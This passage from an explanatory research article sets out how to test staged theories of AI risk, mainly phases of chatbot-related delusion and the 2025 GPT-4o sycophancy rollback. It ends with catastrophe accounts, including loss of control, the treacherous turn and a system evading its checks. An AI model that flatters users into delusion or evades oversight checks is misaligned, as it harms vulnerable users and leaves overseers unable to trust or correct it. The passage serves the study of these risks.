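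The index is a self-described early pilot, designed to measure vulnerability before any harm occurs, so it cannot show whether anyone has lost influence. Showing that would require repeating the index every year, reporting the AI indicators separately, and checking whether those indicators worsened before the general health of democracy did.

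## How should a staged theory of AI risk be tested?

Chat logs, incident databases and milestone trackers have not settled any of the four accounts, partly because most of these records were collected for other purposes. In a proper test, researchers decide what would count as a stage and what would count as an exception before any data exist, then follow a group to see what happens. This is most practical for chatbot-related delusions, because there are so many users to follow.

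### Six steps

1. Fix the unit. If the theory is about people, researchers have to join up each person's conversations, including those with other chatbots, before they look for stages.

2. Define each stage so that coders who do not know how a case ended still agree on it. This is difficult. When pairs of clinicians read the 185 reports from the Human Line Project, they agreed about the presence of delusions in only 71% of them. Morrin and colleagues also give the agreement as Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.52 for delusions and 0.35 for recovery. If coders can't agree on who has recovered, nobody can count moves backwards.

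3. State which transitions the theory permits, with numbers. "People usually have an early delusion first" might become "at least 90% of people with a fixed delusion had an early one first". The theory should also say how long someone must be free of signs to count as recovered.

4. Name the rival explanations and work out what each predicts. If the events are independent, the later one is equally common before and after the earlier one. If they share a common cause, the later event is more common after the earlier one, but preventing the earlier one makes no difference. If the stages are labels on a continuum, the same factors drive every transition equally strongly.

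5. Publish the predictions and the grading rules before anyone sees the data. The rules should say who will grade the results, who will check the grades, and what happens to unclear cases.

6. Follow a whole cohort forward. A cohort is a group that researchers choose before they know what will happen to its members, so it includes people who stop using the chatbot or recover. In the 185 reports, the clinicians identified 8 people who had recovered and 30 who were still ill. The outcome for the other 147 is unclear.

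### Multi-state models

Medical statisticians already have a method for this kind of data, the multi-state model, which consists of a set of states and the rates at which people move between them. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* gives an example with three states: employment, sick leave and permanent disability. People can return to work from sick leave, and they can become permanently disabled without going on sick leave first, so the model allows both backward moves and skipped states.

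To estimate a rate, researchers divide the number of moves by the time during which people could have made them:

rate from A to B = number of moves from A to B / total time people spent in A

This method also handles people who are still under observation when the data end. If someone has had an early delusion for three months at that point, the researchers add three months to the total time and assume nothing about what happened next. The method works only if the people who leave a study resemble those who stay. If some stop replying because they are in hospital, the estimated risk will be too low.

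The simplest models also make the Markov assumption, which *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* discusses at length. Under this assumption, a person's next move depends on their present state and not on how they got there. That may be false for delusions, since someone who has recovered from one might be more prone to delusions than someone who never had one. Researchers could allow for this by making "recovered" a separate state.

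Multi-state models can test the central claim of a stage theory, that different causes drive different transitions. *A Systematic Model Specification Procedure for an Illness-Death Model without Recovery* describes how to estimate the effect of each factor separately for each transition. If lost sleep tripled the rate at which users develop an early delusion but hardly affected the rate at which early delusions become fixed, that would be good evidence of a boundary between early and fixed delusions. If a model that gives lost sleep the same effect on both transitions fits the data just as well, a continuum theory remains plausible.

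### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers follow 10,000 heavy chatbot users for up to a year. Everyone begins in ordinary use, some leave the study early, and 100 develop a fixed delusion. A person-year is one person observed for one year.

| Move | Number of moves | Person-years in the starting state | Moves per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use to early delusion | 450 | 9,000 | 0.05 |
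| Ordinary use to fixed delusion | 12 | 9,000 | 0.0013 |
| Early delusion back to ordinary use | 270 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Early delusion to fixed delusion | 88 | 100 | 0.88 |

Users with an early delusion develop a fixed one at about 660 times the rate of users with no early delusion, but most early delusions fade. Of the 358 that ended during the study, 270 (75%) ended in recovery and 88 (25%) became fixed. Dividing the 88 by all 450 early delusions would give only 20%, because the 450 includes 92 that had not ended when the researchers last saw the person.

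The 12 people who seem to have gone straight to a fixed delusion are a problem for a model that forbids skipping. Its defenders would say that these people did have an early delusion and that the coders missed it. To judge this reply, researchers need to know how often coders miss early delusions. Suppose that a comparison with clinical interviews puts the figure at 5%. A model that forbids skipping then predicts about 5 apparent skips among the 100 people with fixed delusions. A model that allows skipping can fit the 12 exactly. The likelihood ratio in its favour is:

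(0.12 / 0.05)¹² × (0.88 / 0.95)⁸⁸ ≈ 43

This comparison favors the model that allows skipping, because it has an extra number that researchers can adjust to fit the data and so can never fit worse. The usual correction is to take twice the natural logarithm of the ratio and require it to exceed 3.84 for one extra number. Here it is about 7.5, so the model that allows skipping passes. Under this model, about 7 of the 12 people really skipped the early stage, and the coders missed an early delusion in the other 5.

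If the coders missed 10% of early delusions instead of 5%, the ratio would be only about 1.2, and the data could not distinguish the two models. Coders can also see an early delusion where there was none, which would hide real skips. These errors are why the second step, agreeing on the stages, is so important.

Mehta and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare models with and without the chatbot's influence on users. The fuller model had three extra parameters, and the test value was 2,988, far above the threshold of about 7.8 for preferring it. The value is so high partly because the logs contain so many messages, but these come from only 19 people, so the result is weak evidence of how other users would respond.

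### "Always" and "usually"

Suppose that researchers have complete records for 60 people with fixed delusions, and that all 60 had an early delusion first. The true rate of skipping the early stage could still be nearly 5%. If 5% of people skipped it, the chance of seeing no skips in 60 cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something happens in none of *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that did not occur in any trial participant. Researchers would need 300 complete cases to lower this limit from 5% to 1%. In the invented cohort, where one user in 100 developed a fixed delusion, they would have to follow about 30,000 users for a year to get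 that many cases.

The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed an exception. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Sixty cases from a single chatbot's logs are incomplete if some users also talked to another chatbot.

One person who skipped the early stage refutes a theory that everyone passes through it, provided that the person's record is complete and the coders agree on it. A theory that people usually pass through the stage is compatible with one exception, since 59 out of 60 is still 98%, and it is almost impossible to refute unless it gives a number for "usually". If the theory puts the figure at 90% or more, 11 or more exceptions among 60 people would be strong evidence against it, because if 10% of people skip the stage, a sample of 60 would include that many only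 about 3% of the time.

### Blocking a stage

Blocking an early stage and checking whether later ones become rarer, as they did when doctors removed precancerous lesions, is a stronger test than following people forward. Suppose a safeguard halves the number of early delusions in the invented cohort. If early delusions lead to fixed ones, the number of fixed delusions should fall from 100 to about 56, which is half of the 88 that followed an early delusion plus the 12 that did not. If lost sleep causes both kinds of delusion independently, the number should stay near 100.

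The safeguard has to affect only the early stage. A chatbot that refuses to confirm odd beliefs might prevent new delusions, but it might also weaken fixed ones directly. Researchers could look separately at users who already had an early delusion when the safeguard was introduced. If they benefit as much as everyone else, the safeguard probably does more than keep people out of the early stage. As with the radon videos, matching different kinds of help to different stages would test whether the boundary between stages is real.

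Researchers can't ethically make users deluded on purpose, but they can run experiments on milder effects. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. The effect in the title suggests that a chatbot could start to draw people away from others before they have any delusion, which matters for the order of the phases. However, finding company less satisfying is much milder than becoming isolated.

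A company could also give a promising new safeguard to a random half of its users first. The other half would serve as a comparison group, and nobody would get a worse chatbot than before.

### The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update

A change that a company makes for all its users at once can serve as a natural experiment. The best-known candidate is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

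The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard sees the update as a turning point, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. A stage theory predicts more specifically that, if sycophancy moves people from ordinary use into early delusion, early delusions should have risen during those few days and fixed delusions only later. If the update mainly strengthened delusions that people already had, severe cases should have risen at once.

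#### What researchers would have to measure

Researchers would need to know which version each person used and when. They would also need daily counts of early delusions, which coders unaware of the dates had identified in the same way before, during and after the update. They would then have to follow the same people for months. Users of other chatbots could show what would have happened anyway:

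effect = (change in rate among ChatGPT users) − (change in rate among users of other chatbots)

For example, if the rate rose from 10 to 16 per 100,000 among ChatGPT users and from 10 to 12 among the others, the estimated effect would be 4 per 100,000.

Diagnoses alone would be too rare to show whether the update had an effect. At the ordinary rate of 27 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, a health service with a million ChatGPT users among its patients would expect about three new cases among them in four days. Even if the update had doubled the rate, the service would have seen only three more, perhaps spread over months as people sought help. Detecting a small effect would require looking for signs in the conversations themselves, across many millions of users.

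#### What else changed

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT access to users' past conversations. People who went through delusional spirals told Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* that this access made the chatbot feel like a close friend who knew them, and some date their crises to the change. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspected that the combination had caused the sycophancy.

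Differences in timing could help separate the effects of ChatGPT's new memory from those of the GPT-4o update. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* reports that the new memory went first to Pro subscribers and was not available in the UK, the European Economic Area and a few other countries. Free users began to get a lighter version on 3 June, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated). If the GPT-4o update reached Europe when it reached other regions, European users had the sycophantic model without the new memory. A rise in early delusions in Europe in late April would point to the update, while a rise only among subscribers elsewhere would point to memory or to the two together.

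Restoring the previous version did not remove GPT-4o either. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases that Bergson and colleagues identified came after GPT-4o's original release in May 2024. This means 86% of the cases came in the last 57% of the study period, but chatbot use was also growing.

#### Whether anyone has measured it

No study of how the withdrawal affected users' mental health seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest is probably *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum. The share of posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

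The peak is consistent with the update having an effect, but the rise began almost a year earlier, soon after GPT-4o's original release. Dai and colleagues averaged the posts over 30 days, which would blur an event lasting less than a week, and they did not do the formal analysis needed for a causal claim. Most people in their data posted only once, so the posts can't be used to track people from one stage to another.

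OpenAI may have better evidence. Before the release, it gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product and normally assigns people to them at random. The ratings and patterns of use it looked at seemed good. If OpenAI kept the records, it could check whether those users later showed more signs of delusion than the comparison group. The sample may be too small to reveal an effect, but random assignment would rule out most other explanations for any difference.

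A longer-lasting change came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. *DelusionEval* (2026) found behaviour linked to delusions at a rate of 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, a later version of GPT-5. A drop that large might visibly affect users. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints. The people who went back to it were probably those most attached to it, so comparing them with everyone else would confuse the effect of the model with existing differences between the users.

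### Access to the records

Testing the phases requires both AI conversations and diagnoses for the same people over several years. AI companies hold the conversations and health services the diagnoses, and no outside researcher is known to have this combined data.

Users can supply some deployment data themselves. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people, about half of them in the United States, to request and donate their ChatGPT histories. These contained about 825,000 exchanges, with dates and the model used, and covered an average of almost two years per person.

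Such histories are useful for studying how ordinary use changes. They are less useful for studying the later phases, since one would expect only about 0.16 new psychotic disorders among 300 people in two years. A test of a stage theory also has to include people who tried the chatbot and soon stopped, but Karnam and colleagues excluded them by requiring at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

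*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for the later phases, clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The paper also recommends asking people about their certainty and sleep, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. This would produce much better case histories, but it would still start with people who became ill, so researchers would also need to recruit ordinary users in the same way.

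Outside researchers could analyze chat and health records without taking copies of anyone's conversations. An independent body could replace names with codes, link the two sets of records, and keep them on secure computers. Researchers would write their analysis using made-up data, and the body would run it on the real records and release only the totals. The body should also keep a public list of every analysis it runs, so that neither a company nor a researcher can quietly drop an unwelcome result.

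Privacy rules could make testing harder, because data holders often withhold very small counts that might identify someone. If a theory says that nobody skips a stage, a count of one or two exceptions is the most important result. Instead of publishing the count, the data holder could confirm that at least one clear exception exists, without revealing anything else about the person.

### Testing accounts of catastrophe

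Researchers can't observe many civilisations to see which lose control of AI, so no cohort study can estimate how often the last transition happens. They can still choose a unit of analysis, define the early stages, name rival theories and publish predictions. They can also follow agents and companies through the stages that have begun, and test whether blocking an early failure makes somewhat more serious ones less common.

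Small samples limit what can be learned from the early stages. If three AI companies all reached their milestones in the predicted order, up to 63% of companies could still be exceptions. In AISI's hacking exercise, five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Even after a million agent runs without a serious failure, the failure rate could be as high as three per million, or 3,000 failures a year if agents made a billion runs a year. These limits apply only to similar systems in similar conditions, and a more capable model might behave differently.

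Breaking a catastrophe into parts helps to identify what researchers can measure. Srivastava and Sah divide the expected loss from an automated system into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, level of automation) × average severity of harm

A company can estimate the first factor from its logs, and the second by planting harmless faults and counting how many get past its checks. The treacherous turn is harder to assess, because the company can't observe the severity of a catastrophe that has never happened, and its checks may not work as well against a system that is trying to evade them.

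Working backwards from a single disaster is not an adequate test of a staged theory. Srivastava and Sah do this with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Using assumed figures for automation and maximum loss, they infer a 98% probability of failure for each deployment. One loss cannot establish that probability without data on how many similar deployments went well.

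The table gives a possible test for each account. For the three accounts that concern catastrophe, the tests cover the causal links before the final outcome.

| Account | Observation that would support it | Observation that would refute it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of chatbot-related delusion | Different factors drive early and fixed delusions, and preventing early ones makes fixed ones rarer | Most people become isolated before any delusion, or the same factors drive every transition equally | Dated chat histories for a whole cohort, linked to health records |
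| *AI 2027* | Progress accelerates dramatically at companies that fully automate AI research | Several companies fully automate AI research, but their progress barely accelerates | Measures of research speed at each company, checked by outsiders |
| From minor agent failures to loss of control | Training against one minor failure alone makes serious failures rarer, with access and safeguards unchanged | Minor failures become much rarer, but serious ones stay just as common under the same conditions | Logs of all agent runs, including uneventful ones, with each agent's access and safeguards |
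| Gradual disempowerment | Governments that come to depend less on people's work because of AI later become less responsive to citizens | Governments stop depending on people's work but remain just as responsive for decades | Yearly figures from many countries on AI use, taxes from wages and government responsiveness |
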